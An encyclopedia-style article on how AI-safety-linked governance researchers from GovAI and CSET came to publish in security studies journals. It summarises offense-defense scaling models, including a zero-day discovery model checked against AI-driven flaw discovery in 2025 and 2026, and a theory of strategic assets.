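# AI governance researchers from the AI safety community in security studies journals

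## AI governance researchers and the journals of security studies

Since 2019, a few researchers who worry about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence have published articles in academic journals about war and military power. Most of them have worked at or with the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in Britain or the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in Washington. Both have roots in the AI safety community, a network of researchers, funders and organizations concerned about severe harm from advanced AI. The researchers work in AI governance, the study and design of the rules, institutions and policies that shape how people build and use AI.

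Security studies is a much older field than AI governance. It is the part of international relations that studies war, threats, military power and their control. Its scholars work in university departments and publish in journals where anonymous peers review each submission. AI governance researchers mostly write reports for officials and companies, posts for community forums, and working papers, which are drafts made public before or without peer review. They rarely write articles for security journals, which require a different kind of writing.

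### GovAI, CSET and the Oxford initiative

Allan Dafoe, then an associate professor at the University of Oxford, founded GovAI in 2018 within Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied humanity's long-term prospects. Two groups preceded it, one at Yale from 2016 and one at Oxford from 2017. GovAI's current director, Ben Garfinkel, was presumably counting from the Yale group when he wrote at the start of 2026 that GovAI was ten years old. In 2021 Dafoe took a senior post at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Oxford would not allow him to hold both posts, and GovAI became an independent nonprofit.

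GovAI's money comes from philanthropy. According to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the donors that year included the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Longview Philanthropy and Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy. GovAI spent $11.9 million in 2025 and ended the year with 40 full-time staff. It also listed 28 publications, reports and working papers, on topics such as the cost of a data center in the United Arab Emirates, the labeling of AI agents under European law, and the chance that AI helps a lone attacker start an epidemic. The list gives authors and titles but not venues, so it doesn't show whether any of the work appeared in a security studies journal, but none of the titles reads like an article on war between states.

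CSET is younger and started with far more money. In January 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $55 million over five years to launch it at Georgetown University. Muehlhauser (2019) announced the grant on February 28 in *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank*. According to Georgetown University's *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence Policy Comes to Georgetown*, the center is in the School of Foreign Service and its founding director was Jason Matheny. Matheny had run IARPA, the research organization of the US intelligence agencies.

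The funder's reasons were already partly a security studies argument. In Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, the staff wrote that national security officials often care too much about technological superiority. They argued that a lead does not guarantee safety, because it does not prevent accidents or address "emergent effects", harms that appear only in a whole system and can't be found by inspecting one part of it. They gave the First World War as an example. Arms races are also emergent effects, as are first strikes by a side that fears losing its weapons if it waits. Single-minded pursuit of superiority could make all of these dangers worse, so giving officials better advice seemed worthwhile. The staff also worried that useful advice might be impossible so early, and that attention from a new think tank might bring on premature regulation.

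CSET's launch money came from the AI safety community, and so did Helen Toner, its first director of strategy, who had worked at Open Philanthropy and been a research affiliate of GovAI. But many of the other founders came from the CIA, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security, so calling CSET an AI safety organization would be too simple. Open Philanthropy gave a further $8 million and then $38.9 million in 2021, but it is not among the donors named in CSET's *2025 Annual Report* (2026); the largest that year were Craig Falls and Google.org. CSET's staff write for policymakers. They publish reports, translations, data tools and a newsletter, and they testify before Congress. One 2025 report used nearly 3,000 AI-related contract awards to trace how Chinese companies supply the Chinese military.

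The Oxford Martin School, a research school within the University of Oxford, launched the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative in September 2023. Its stated aim was to anticipate the risks of AI and help governments regulate them (Oxford Martin School, *New programmes to focus on challenges of Net Zero*, 2023). Robert Trager, a scholar of international relations, and Michael Osborne, a specialist in machine learning, lead the initiative together (Oxford Martin School, *Governing AI for the public good*, 2026). Open Philanthropy also funded this initiative, with a grant of about $5.4 million in March 2025 for a program in technical AI governance (Good Ventures, *University of Oxford — Oxford AI Governance Initiative*). The initiative's recent papers cover topics including tests of AI systems, a tax on AI use, and a blueprint for developing advanced AI across several countries.

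The initiative is too new to have shaped the earlier journal articles, and it is relevant to this history mainly because of Trager. He also leads GovAI's work on international governance and, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Robert Trager*, has published in several leading political science journals. The three organizations are also connected through GovAI's board, which includes Toner, now CSET's interim executive director, and Toby Ord, a senior researcher at the Oxford initiative. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who wrote two of the articles with Dafoe, is also on the board.

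### The journals

Six journals matter here, and their editors differ in what they want.

*International Security*, published by MIT Press and edited at Harvard, is one of the most prestigious journals in the field. It carries long articles on war, deterrence and grand strategy, often with a lesson for policy. *Security Studies* covers similar subjects but is stricter about theory. Its editors ask for articles that "develop, test, and debate theories of international security". Authors may discuss what their findings mean for policy, but the editors reject articles that are mainly about policy, a rule that excludes most of what GovAI and CSET produce.

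The *Journal of Strategic Studies* publishes more history. Military historians as well as political scientists write for it on strategy, defense policy and the conduct of war. Readers of the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, which dates from 1957, are more mathematical and are used to statistics, experiments and game theory on conflict between and within states. *International Studies Quarterly* is the main journal of the International Studies Association and covers all of international relations, so a paper on weapons competes for space with papers on trade or migration.

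The *European Journal of International Security* is the youngest of the six. The British International Studies Association started it in 2016 with Cambridge University Press. Its founding editors recalled wanting to bring together security scholars who had drifted into separate camps. The team that took over in 2020 said it was open to any subject, concept or method, according to BISA's *European Journal of International Security* (2020). Articles run to between 9,000 and 12,000 words, and the journal's *Aims and Scope* lists original analysis of a salient policy issue as one of the grounds for publication, along with new data and innovative theory. A researcher from a policy institute would need to adapt their work less for this journal than for *Security Studies*.

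### From submission to print

All six journals handle submissions in much the same way. The author submits a manuscript with no name on it. An editor reads it first and either rejects it or sends it to referees, usually scholars who have written on the same subject. According to Security Studies' *About this journal*, every article there has passed an editor's screening and then a review by at least two independent referees. The review is "double-anonymous", meaning the author and the referees do not know each other's identities.

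The editor weighs the referees' reports and rarely accepts a paper outright at this stage. The author usually gets either a rejection or an invitation to revise and resubmit, which means rewriting the paper and adding a memo that answers the referees point by point. The editor often sends both back to the same referees. All this can easily take a year. Publishers then put the article online and may assign it to a printed issue only much later, so one article can have two dates.

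A referee who searches online for the title of a public working paper will find its authors, so the review is no longer anonymous. The editors of *Security Studies* also refuse manuscripts containing substantial amounts of text that has already appeared elsewhere, though political science journals generally do not treat a circulated draft as a publication.

Think tank reports can go through review too. For a 2025 report on AI and bioterrorism, GovAI researcher Luca Righetti had six subject experts and five "superforecasters" (people with an outstanding record at prediction) check the estimates. But a research institute decides for itself whether its report is ready, while at a journal an outside editor decides, on the advice of referees who may have no interest in AI.

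Those referees want a puzzle, meaning something that existing theory gets wrong or cannot explain. An important topic is not enough. They expect the author to know the literature on the puzzle and to say what the new article changes, and the editors of *Security Studies* add that authors should write for the whole field, not only for colleagues in their own specialty. The article also needs evidence, which may be a set of historical cases, data, or a formal model, in which the author writes assumptions as mathematics and works out what follows from them.

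*Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz 2018) illustrates the form well, although it appeared in the *Texas National Security Review*, which is not one of the six journals. Michael Horowitz, an established scholar of military innovation, recalled that the British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 and used its planes as spotters for battleships. The Japanese and American navies saw the carrier as a mobile airfield and transformed war at sea. So the inventor of a technology need not be the one who gains from it. According to Horowitz's adoption capacity theory, the money and organizational upheaval an innovation requires determine how fast it spreads and whom it favors.

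He then applied the theory to AI. If military AI grows out of commercial AI, it should spread quickly, and the first country to use it will not keep its advantage for long. If its most important uses come from military laboratories, rivals will find them harder to copy and the leaders will keep more of their advantage. Both conclusions would fit in a one-page policy brief, but for readers in security studies, much of the value lies in the theory behind them.

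### The security dilemma

A newcomer to security studies journals has to know the security dilemma, which comes up whenever security scholars discuss arms races. John Herz named it in 1950, and Robert Jervis gave it its best-known form in 1978. A state that fears attack buys weapons to protect itself. Its neighbors cannot be sure what the weapons are for, so they buy weapons too, and the first state ends up no safer than before, perhaps less safe, although nobody wanted a war. Jervis argued that the severity of the problem depends on how easy it is to attack compared with defending, known as the offense-defense balance, and on whether outsiders can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. States can protect themselves without frightening others much if defense is easier, but they have a reason to strike first if attack is easier. Security scholars had debated the dangers of arms races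 and first strikes for decades before Open Philanthropy's staff wrote about them in relation to AI in 2019.

### The position before 2019

AI governance researchers and security studies scholars had written little for each other. In May 2018 Horowitz noted that, despite the many articles on AI in the popular press, there was little systematic academic work on what it meant for national security. He described a spectrum from narrow AI, which performs a single task such as playing Go, to a superintelligence that might escape human control, with "transformative AI" in between. His article covered only narrow AI and left out the more general systems that the AI safety community cared most about. He reasoned that narrow AI was the most likely to affect militaries over the next two decades and that experts could not agree when anything more general would arrive.

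The AI safety community had the beginnings of its own research program. In August 2018 Dafoe published *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* through the Future of Humanity Institute. He divided the field into the technical landscape (what AI can do and how fast it may improve), AI politics (how governments, companies and publics will behave) and ideal governance (what institutions people should want). Much of the AI politics part covered security studies topics. Dafoe asked when states might begin to treat AI research as a matter of national security, what the strategic consequences would be, and what legal or other tools a government could use to take control of AI companies. He also warned of a race in which rivals sacrifice safety for speed. Dafoe did not set out to answer these questions in the agenda, which GovAI credits with helping to define the field.

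In *Fireside Chat*, Garfinkel told his colleague Markus Anderljung that around 2016 almost nobody was working on the long-term governance of AI, and that much of the early research was "probably more naive". He called late 2018 a low point, when people had changed their reasons for worrying about AI but little published writing reflected the change. Some of the thinking was in unpublished Google Docs, and much of what was published was short blog posts. He was uncomfortable with putting so much work into a field on that basis. He had begun a doctorate in international relations, partly because his highest qualification was an undergraduate degree in an unrelated subject.

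A forum commenter recalled having a friend who shared the concern about AI and sat on the board of a university's international relations publication, but the commenter could not find anyone to write a paper for it. The comment has no clear date and may describe a time after 2019, so it is poor evidence about the early years. It does suggest that a friendly contact at a journal was of little use without someone willing to write.

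### The articles

Five articles from the years that followed are central to this history:

- 2019, *Journal of Strategic Studies*: Garfinkel and Dafoe, "How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?", on what happens to attack and defense as both sides invest more.
- 2021, *Security Studies*: Ding and Dafoe, *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, on which goods and technologies deserve a state's special attention.
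- 2023, *European Journal of International Security*: Ding and Dafoe, "Engines of Power", on electricity as a guide to what AI may do to military power.
- 2023, *Journal of Conflict Resolution*: Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Trager, "Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races", a formal model of rivals racing for a dangerous technology.
- 2024, *International Studies Quarterly*: Horowitz and Lauren Kahn of CSET, "Bending the Automation Bias Curve", an experiment on how readily people defer to a machine's advice.

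## Offense-defense scaling in the Journal of Strategic Studies

In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argued that when two neighboring countries both double the size of their armies, the increases often do not cancel out, so invasion can become easier or harder. In some kinds of conflict, growth on both sides first helps the attacker and later helps the defender. They called this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling, or OD-scaling, and thought it could help in judging how AI will affect security.

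### The special issue

The article went online on August 22, 2019, in a special issue of the *Journal of Strategic Studies* on emerging technologies and strategic stability. The editors were the political scientists Todd Sechser of the University of Virginia, Neil Narang of the University of California, Santa Barbara, and Caitlin Talmadge of Georgetown. Garfinkel and Dafoe do not explain how they came to join the issue. They were writing for it by the spring, since their working paper *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, dated May 21, lists several of the issue's other articles in a footnote. The European Research Council, a public body, funded the work.

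The other contributors wrote about autonomous weapons, hypersonic missiles, 3D printing in nuclear programs, military dependence on computer networks, and escalation in the Cold War. According to Grauer (2020), who reviewed the whole issue in *Article Review 137*, the editors wanted to challenge the common view that new weapons would make the world much more dangerous. They argued that few technologies in history had changed the basic dynamics of conflict and that the new ones would probably have mixed, even contradictory, effects. An article in which the same technology favors first one side and then the other suited that argument well.

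The editors used "strategic stability" to mean that states have little reason to race for arms in peacetime, strike first in a crisis, or escalate once a war has begun. Grauer placed Garfinkel and Dafoe's article under peacetime stability.

### The older definitions

Scholars broadly agree on what the offense-defense balance is, but not on how to measure it. In 1978, Jervis asked how much a state must spend on defense to offset each dollar the other side spends on forces that could attack, and whether a state should strike first or wait, given the forces it already has. Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann later argued that the advantage of striking first was separate from the balance. Garfinkel and Dafoe accepted this, so their article covers only what each side gets for its investment.

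In 1995, Sean Lynn-Jones expressed the offense-defense balance as a ratio. If a state must invest $3 million to mount a successful offensive against a state that has invested $1 million in defense, the balance is 3:1. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that this definition tacitly assumes that the ratio alone decides the outcome, however much the two sides spend. If $3 million is just enough to beat $1 million, then $6 million must be just enough to beat $2 million.

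Glaser and Kaufmann's own definition was the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. This avoids the problem because the ratio can differ for each size of defending force, though they did not point this out. Under both definitions, an attack also either succeeds or fails, with no chance involved. This poorly describes, for example, a campaign of cyberattacks on a country's infrastructure, which may do anything from no damage to a great deal.

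Garfinkel and Dafoe used the example of a border wall to explain why the ratio might change with scale. A wall along half the border achieves little, because the attacker can go around it. A wall along the whole border costs twice as much but is far more than twice as hard to overcome. They compared this with the Maginot Line, the fortifications France built along part of its eastern border before the Second World War. The line did not cover the Belgian frontier, partly because of the cost, and Germany's plan of attack exploited the gap. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought the defense would plausibly have done notably better if both countries had had twice the resources.

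### The contest success function

Garfinkel and Dafoe replaced the fixed ratio with a contest success function, a tool that economists use to study competition. It is a formula that turns each side's investment into an expected outcome:

E[S] = F(A, D)

A is the attacker's investment, D is the defender's, and S measures how well the attack goes. E[S] is the expected value of S, or its average over chance outcomes. The analyst chooses the units. S might be the area of territory captured, its economic value, or 1 for success and 0 for failure. Investments might be measured in dollars, military capability, or the welfare lost by making them. Welfare often matters most to strategy but is hard to measure.

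The function covers every possible pair of investments, and the offense-defense balance is a summary of it. The authors proposed two such summaries. Ratio-for-success starts from a result, s, and asks what it costs the attacker:

ratio-for-success = D ÷ (the smallest A for which F(A, D) = s)

A larger number means an easier attack. This is Glaser and Kaufmann's definition turned upside down and extended to partial success.

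Success-from-a-ratio measures how well an attack goes when the defender invests r times as much as the attacker, for a given r.

success-from-a-ratio = F(D/r, D)

When r is 1, the two sides invest equally. The idea came from Stephen Van Evera, who had suggested measuring the balance by the chance that an aggressor could conquer a state with comparable resources.

Both numbers can change as D grows. Scaling is offensive if they rise and defensive if they fall. Under OD-scaling, they rise while investment is low and fall once it is high enough. In Lynn-Jones's definition, ratio-for-success does not change.

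### Armies on a border

The basic idea predates the article. In 1960 the British strategist Basil Liddell Hart argued that defenders need a certain density of troops along a front, below which an attacker can mass its forces against the gaps. John Mearsheimer and others later used the idea to estimate what NATO needed to stop a Soviet invasion. In 1991 Stephen Biddle and colleagues built a model of ground combat with several dozen parameters, in which adding troops on both sides helps the attacker when force levels are low and the defender when they are high. Garfinkel and Dafoe wanted a much simpler model that would explain this pattern.

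In their model, the attacker can try to break through at any of several points on a border. The defender cannot tell which points the attacker will choose, so the best it can do is spread its troops evenly. The attacker concentrates its troops at a few points, but only up to a limit, because soldiers and vehicles packed too closely get in each other's way and suffer more from artillery. The defenders fight from cover, and by an old rule of thumb an attacker needs three times their strength at the point of attack. The attacker's success, S, is the size of the force that gets through.

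The paper's example has ten points, and the attacker needs a two-to-one advantage to win at any of them. One unit of force is the most that is useful at a single point. If each side has one unit, the defender spreads its unit evenly across the ten points and the attacker sends all of its unit to one. The attacker meets a tenth of a unit there, loses twice that amount, and gets 0.8 units through. With two or three units on each side, 1.2 units get through, and with four the figure falls back to 0.8. With five, nothing gets through, because the defender has half a unit at every point, which is enough to stop a whole unit.

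Garfinkel and Dafoe used the Normandy landings of 1944 as a case study. Allied deception made the Germans spread their forces over many possible landing sites, so the Allies had superior numbers on the beaches they chose. Congestion on Sword Beach suggests that the Allies were close to the limit of useful concentration. Garfinkel and Dafoe reasoned that the Germans could have defended every plausible site more easily if both armies had been much larger, and that the Allies might not have landed enough troops to achieve their aims if both had been much smaller. Nobody can check either claim, so Normandy illustrates the model but does not really test it.

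### Undiscovered software flaws

The second model is more relevant to AI. It is about zero days, which are software flaws that the software's developers and users do not know about. The attacker gains a zero day when it finds a flaw that the defender, meaning everyone with an interest in fixing the software, has not found.

Let N be the total number of flaws. One unit of effort finds one flaw on average, until there are none left. The two sides search independently, and no new flaws appear in the meantime. The number of zero days that the attacker can expect to hold is then:

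E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) ÷ N

The first part is the number of flaws the attacker finds. The rest is the share of all flaws that the defender has missed. The "min" is there because nobody can find more flaws than exist. With ten flaws and equal effort on both sides, the formula gives these results:

| Effort on each side | Flaws the attacker finds | Share the defender misses | Zero days the attacker can expect |
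|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 8/10 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 5/10 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 8 | 2/10 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

When both sides search only a little, they rarely find the same flaws, so extra effort mostly helps the attacker find ones the defender hasn't. When both search a lot, the defender already knows about most of what the attacker finds. Once the defender has found all ten flaws, the ratio of investments no longer matters, and an attacker who puts in twice the defender's effort still gains nothing.

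Ratio-for-success follows the same curve. To expect one zero day, the attacker needs an effort of 1.25 when the defender's is 2, an effort of 2 when the defender's is 5, and an effort of 5 when the defender's is 8. These are about 63, 40 and 63 percent of the defender's effort, so no single ratio can describe the contest.

Eric Rescorla, a computer security expert, argued in 2005 that when a defender finds a flaw, an attacker is unlikely to have found the same one. Searching for flaws would then do little to reduce the number that attackers know about, and more investment on both sides would strongly favor attackers. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model gives the same result at low levels of investment. The result changes once defenders can find a large share of all flaws, which in 2019 was still a distant prospect for most software.

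Garfinkel and Dafoe treated better AI tools for finding software flaws as an increase in both sides' effort. Other things being equal, such tools would help attackers first and defenders later. But automated tools might tend to find the same flaws as one another, and any overlap helps the defender, so they called the short-run effect ambiguous. They were more confident that defenders would benefit in the long run, provided that tools became good enough for defenders to find most of their flaws faster than programmers introduced new ones.

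### When to expect the pattern

The border and the software have a common structure. In both, the attacker has a set of possible ways in, and each side's investment buys coverage of some of them. Garfinkel and Dafoe showed that four conditions are together enough to produce OD-scaling:

- **Local defense superiority:** an attack achieves almost nothing at a point that the defender covers fully.
- **Defensive saturation:** with enough investment, the defender can cover every point fully.
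- **Gap exploitation:** at some lower level of investment, the attacker is likely to cover at least one point much better than the defender does, and to achieve something there.
- **Aggregative success:** the whole attack fails if it fails at every point, and achieves something if it succeeds at any of them.

With no investment, the attacker achieves nothing. As investment grows, the attacker finds gaps to exploit, but once the defender has closed them all, the attacker again achieves nothing.

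Missile defense probably fails the saturation condition. The paper considers a warship protected only by interceptors, which are missiles that shoot down other missiles. In a standard model by Alan Washburn and Moshe Kress, each interceptor has a fixed chance of hitting its target. If that chance is 80 percent, for example, ten interceptors against ten missiles let two through on average, and a hundred against a hundred let twenty through. Growth on both sides therefore keeps helping the attacker. To reverse this, the ship would need to fire interceptors so densely that no missile could pass, but they would then interfere with and destroy one another. A ship can also store and launch only a limited number of interceptors.

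Drone swarms might be different, because defending drones could hover around a target, coordinate their movements, and take on several attackers in turn, which makes saturation easier to imagine. Garfinkel and Dafoe called OD-scaling "plausible but far from certain" in this case. They assumed that the main defense against drones would be other drones, and noted that the result would matter less if guns worked better.

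### Quantity and foresight

New technology can create a new form of conflict, as computers did, or change an old one, as machine guns did. It can also give both sides more of what they already have. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought scholars had neglected this last effect, understandably, because technology does little to increase the number of soldiers in an army. But software is cheap to copy, and drones may become cheap to build. They expected AI to increase the number of weapons states deploy and the number of software flaws they discover, making the effects of scale much harder to ignore.

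In December 2019, Garfinkel and Dafoe developed the point for a wider audience in *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance*, published in the online national security magazine *War on the Rocks*. They borrowed the political scientist Samuel Huntington's distinction between qualitative and quantitative change. The first dreadnought battleships were a qualitative change, and the race between Britain and Germany to build more of them was a quantitative one. The effects of qualitative change are hard to predict because armies have to work out new tactics by trial and error. Before the First World War, most analysts failed to see how far machine guns and barbed wire had shifted the balance toward defense. Changes in quantity might follow more regular patterns, but Garfinkel and Dafoe acknowledged that AI's greatest effect could still come from a qualitative change that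 nobody had foreseen.

### Objections

Both models are very simple. They leave out mountains and rivers, reinforcements that arrive during battles, and the fact that some software flaws are much easier to find than others. Garfinkel and Dafoe examined these simplifications in an appendix. They allowed for reinforcements, more realistic losses in battle, overlap between the two sides' discoveries, and diminishing returns to searching, and concluded that reasonable changes left the basic mechanism intact. For invasions, they could also point to Biddle's far more detailed model, which gives the same pattern, but they had no similar support for the software model.

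Another limitation is that each side makes all of its investment at once, in a single round, with no second wave of attackers or later salvo of missiles. The authors acknowledged this in a footnote, where they guessed that adding more rounds would not usually change the pattern but said they had not yet explored the question in depth. The problem seems serious for software, since developers keep adding code and a defender who has found every flaw today may have new ones next month.

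Scholars also dispute Jervis and Van Evera's claim that war is more likely when attacking is easier. Fearon (1997), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, suggested that an advantage for offense on land might make the results of war more variable, which could deter cautious leaders from starting one. Erik Gartzke argued that an advantage for offense in cyberspace could support defense in the physical world. Garfinkel and Dafoe declined to take sides, so their models do not depend on how the dispute is resolved, but they also could not say whether OD-scaling makes war more or less likely.

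A later GovAI paper, *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, models how the balance affects states' welfare. In the model, states are best off when defense has a large advantage, because they can deter attack with few weapons. They are worst off when offense has an intermediate advantage, because they need many weapons to deter attack and any wars are large. When offense has a very large advantage, war is likely but tends to be smaller, quicker and less costly. If this is right, the point in OD-scaling where the attacker's advantage peaks may not be the worst for the states involved.

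Grauer praised the special issue but objected that Garfinkel and Dafoe did not seem to define strategic stability, and that the contributors mostly studied new technologies one at a time, although states will use many of them together. He also asked how leaders' perceptions of the balance might affect OD-scaling. This question is difficult for the article because leaders act on the balance they believe in, and they can be badly wrong about it, as the First World War showed.

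### The software prediction in 2025 and 2026

AI has greatly increased the discovery of software flaws. In 2025, open-source projects could expect most AI-generated flaw reports to be worthless, according to *Vulnerabilities and Best Practices in an LLM World* (2026) by ISRG, an internet security nonprofit. By mid-2026, most were fairly good. In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding flaws. That June, notable organizations disclosed about 1,300 serious flaws, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos (Emberson, *Disclosed CVEs*, 2026). By November 13, more than 100,000 flaws had been publicly disclosed that year, over double the total for 2025 (Hendrix and Faler, *Bugmageddon?*, 2026).

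Some defenders already believe that saturation is within reach. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used an early version of Mythos to find 271 flaws and fixed them in a single release. In *The zero-days are numbered*, the company wrote that security had favored offense until now because attackers need only one gap, but that defects are finite and defenders are becoming able to find them all. Garfinkel and Dafoe made almost the same argument about the long run.

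Firefox had not reached that point, however. According to a Taiwanese news report, *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞* (何, 2026), an OpenAI model has found another 81 flaws in the browser since April. The Firefox team now spends 27 percent of its engineering effort fixing security flaws, up from about 10 percent a year earlier.

The maintainer of radare2, a free program for analyzing software, described a similar experience in *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026). The maintainer fixed all the flaws that OpenAI's tool had found early in the year, then received 372 more reports from Anthropic's tool in the fall. If AI tools all tended to find the same flaws, the second search should have found little. But this is weak evidence about overlap, because it comes from only one project and the second tool may have been better.

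It is harder to say whether attackers have gained first, as the model would suggest. In July the security company VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited just 1 percent of the flaws discovered with AI, and one of its researchers said that AI was so far helping research more than exploitation (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*). But by the end of September, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) had presented evidence that AI was measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. Woollacott (2026) reported in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* that the number of exploitations had almost doubled.

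The growth in exploitation is consistent with the prediction but does not confirm it, because none of these figures measures S, the number of flaws that only attackers know about. Disclosures mostly reflect what defenders have found, and attackers can also exploit publicly known flaws that some users have not fixed.

Attackers and defenders have also not been increasing their effort equally. Anthropic and OpenAI gave Mozilla free access to advanced models so it could search its own code. In the ten-flaw example, if the defender's effort is 8 and the attacker's is 2, the attacker is left with only 0.4 expected zero days. If defenders get the best tools first, they may avoid most of the period in which attackers gain, which would make the prediction harder to test.

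A larger problem is that in the model a flaw becomes harmless as soon as the defender finds it. In reality somebody has to fix it, and Hendrix and Faler report that AI has been finding flaws faster than companies and governments can fix them. In July, Microsoft fixed a record 622 flaws in one monthly release. Rushed repairs may have caused outages in November at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, the US Federal Aviation Administration and elsewhere. In the ten-flaw example, if both sides make an effort of 8 but the defender has fixed only five of the eight flaws it found, the attacker can expect to hold four usable flaws instead of 1.6. 何 reports that Ajit Varma, the head of Firefox, is more optimistic and thinks engineers can fix flaws before attackers use them.

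The model also leaves out newly introduced flaws, and AI now writes much software as well as checking it. Mozilla warned in a footnote that code could become too complex for people to understand, with the number of bugs growing at least as fast as the ability to find them. Defenders could then keep getting better at searching without ever reaching saturation.

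## Strategic assets in Security Studies

Governments call many goods strategic, from steel to computer chips, usually without a test for which ones qualify. The label matters because it brings money and the attention of senior officials. *The Logic of Strategic Assets* went online in *Security Studies* in June 2021, about a year and a half after the first public draft. In it, Ding and Dafoe proposed that an asset is strategic when it has important side effects that give one country an advantage over its rivals, and when companies and military branches will not handle those side effects well on their own.

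### A label without a test

The paper opens with the trade dispute between the United States and China. A March 2018 report by the US Trade Representative on unfair Chinese trade practices referred 116 times to "Made in China 2025", a Chinese plan to support ten "strategic industries", including robotics, low-energy vehicles and medical devices. In October the US Treasury began to scrutinize foreign investment in "critical technologies" more closely. That category included "emerging and foundational technologies", a term nobody had defined.

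The confusion was much older than the trade dispute. In 1985 the political scientist David Baldwin noted that scholars had been arguing for thirty years about what a strategic good was. Many people relied on instinct, as the economist David Teece observed in 1991: "they know a strategic industry when they see one".

Ding and Dafoe sorted the earlier theories into three groups. The first defined strategic goods as those useful in war, a view that still shapes export controls, especially in the United States. The second was based on how easily a country could replace a good if it lost its supply. The third, from trade economics, focused on industries in which government support could help national companies win business from foreign ones. Ding and Dafoe drew on all three and tried to explain what the useful parts had in common.

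### The formula

Their answer was a formula:

strategic level of an asset = importance × externality × nationalization

Importance is the asset's economic or military usefulness. Freight transport, for example, contributes more to economic growth than high-end fashion does.

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than whoever makes the decision. A company that pays for basic research gets only part of the benefit, because other companies learn from the results, so it does less research than would be best for the country. Economists usually apply the idea to companies, but Ding and Dafoe also applied it to military organizations, where, for example, a navy has little reason to spend its budget on something that would mainly help the army.

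Nationalization here means the degree to which the externality is rivalrous between countries, not state ownership. A rivalrous externality gives one country an advantage that its rivals do not share. Basic medical research has large externalities but scores low on this factor because its benefits spread easily to other countries. A government may still want to fund it because it makes everyone healthier, but does not need to do so to keep up with a rival.

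The authors called the formula rough and gave no units or scales for the three factors. Multiplying them rules out any asset that scores close to zero on one factor, however high it scores on the others, so even a vital asset can fail the test. An army cannot do without machine guns, but they are easy to make and buy, and an army that needs more already has every reason to get them. Nuclear weapons are about as important as an asset can be, but they may also score low because the governments that own them already manage their effects on the whole country.

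Nuclear weapons may not count as strategic under the formula, which is odd because armed forces call them strategic weapons. The result makes sense if the formula measures how much *more* attention an asset needs. But then an asset can score low either because it doesn't need a president's attention, like machine guns, or because it already gets the attention it needs, like nuclear weapons. An official who took a low score as permission to stop paying attention would be making a serious mistake in the second case.

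An asset's score also depends on the country's strategy and on the period. A state that relies on a large army has different needs from one that relies on a navy or on trade. Ding and Dafoe wrote mainly about a great power competing with its equals, but in a footnote they considered a state that wanted influence through culture and reputation, for which a film industry like Hollywood might be strategic. In the same footnote, they thanked an anonymous reviewer for pointing out that whether a state cares more about wealth or military power affects an asset's importance but not its externality.

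### Three strategic logics

Ding and Dafoe focused mostly on the externality factor, which they considered the most revealing. They described three common forms of it, which they called strategic logics.

In the cumulative logic, early success makes later success easier, so newcomers struggle to enter the industry. Aircraft engines, the main example, take a great deal of research and years of manufacturing experience to build well. Chinese defense companies still lagged behind the leading producers despite government support. A private company may decide that catching up isn't worth the cost even when it would be worth it for the country. Stealth fighters and online social networks have similar barriers to entry.

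Railroads in the United States between 1850 and 1890 illustrate the infrastructure logic. They let workers move to new places, let factories grow by selling to distant customers, and made wholesale food distribution possible across the country. Railroad companies could not charge for all these benefits, so they had too little reason to build. The paper classes electricity in the same group, along with radar, which had such effects within the military.

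The dependency logic applies to supplies that an enemy could cut off because they come from only a few places or companies and the buyer has few substitutes. A manufacturer choosing the cheapest supplier in peacetime does not consider the danger to the whole country. In the First World War, Germany needed nitrates for explosives and imported them mostly from Chile, until the British navy blocked the route. A dependency can also end, as Germany's did when its chemists learned to produce nitrates on an industrial scale using nitrogen from the air.

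Ding and Dafoe used oil to show that one asset can follow all three logics. Exploration and refining require large investments, which favors established producers. Cheap fuel changed transport throughout the economy and the armed forces. An enemy could also cut off the supply, as the United States did in the summer of 1941, when it provided about 80 percent of Japan's oil.

Japan attacked Pearl Harbor a few months later, and historians generally count the embargo among the reasons. The formula can identify a rival's dependency but does not predict how the rival will respond when someone exploits it, which is a large omission for readers used to thinking about the security dilemma.

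### The rivalry with Japan

In the late 1980s many Americans feared that Japan would overtake the United States in technology. Ding and Dafoe examined this period for two kinds of mistakes. A false positive was an asset the US government treated as strategic without good reason, and a false negative was a strategic asset it overlooked.

Machine tools, which cut and shape metal parts, were a false positive, meaning a good wrongly treated as strategic. No country can make modern weapons without them, and in 1986 the Reagan administration, citing national security, got Japan and Taiwan to limit machine tool exports to the United States. But usefulness in war only shows that a good is important, which isn't enough to make it strategic, and American factories could buy machine tools from several countries.

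The "high-tech" label caused similar errors because officials tended to assume that technologically advanced industries were strategic. But an industry can spend heavily on research and still capture most of the benefits itself, or face so many competitors that no foreign government could cut off the supply.

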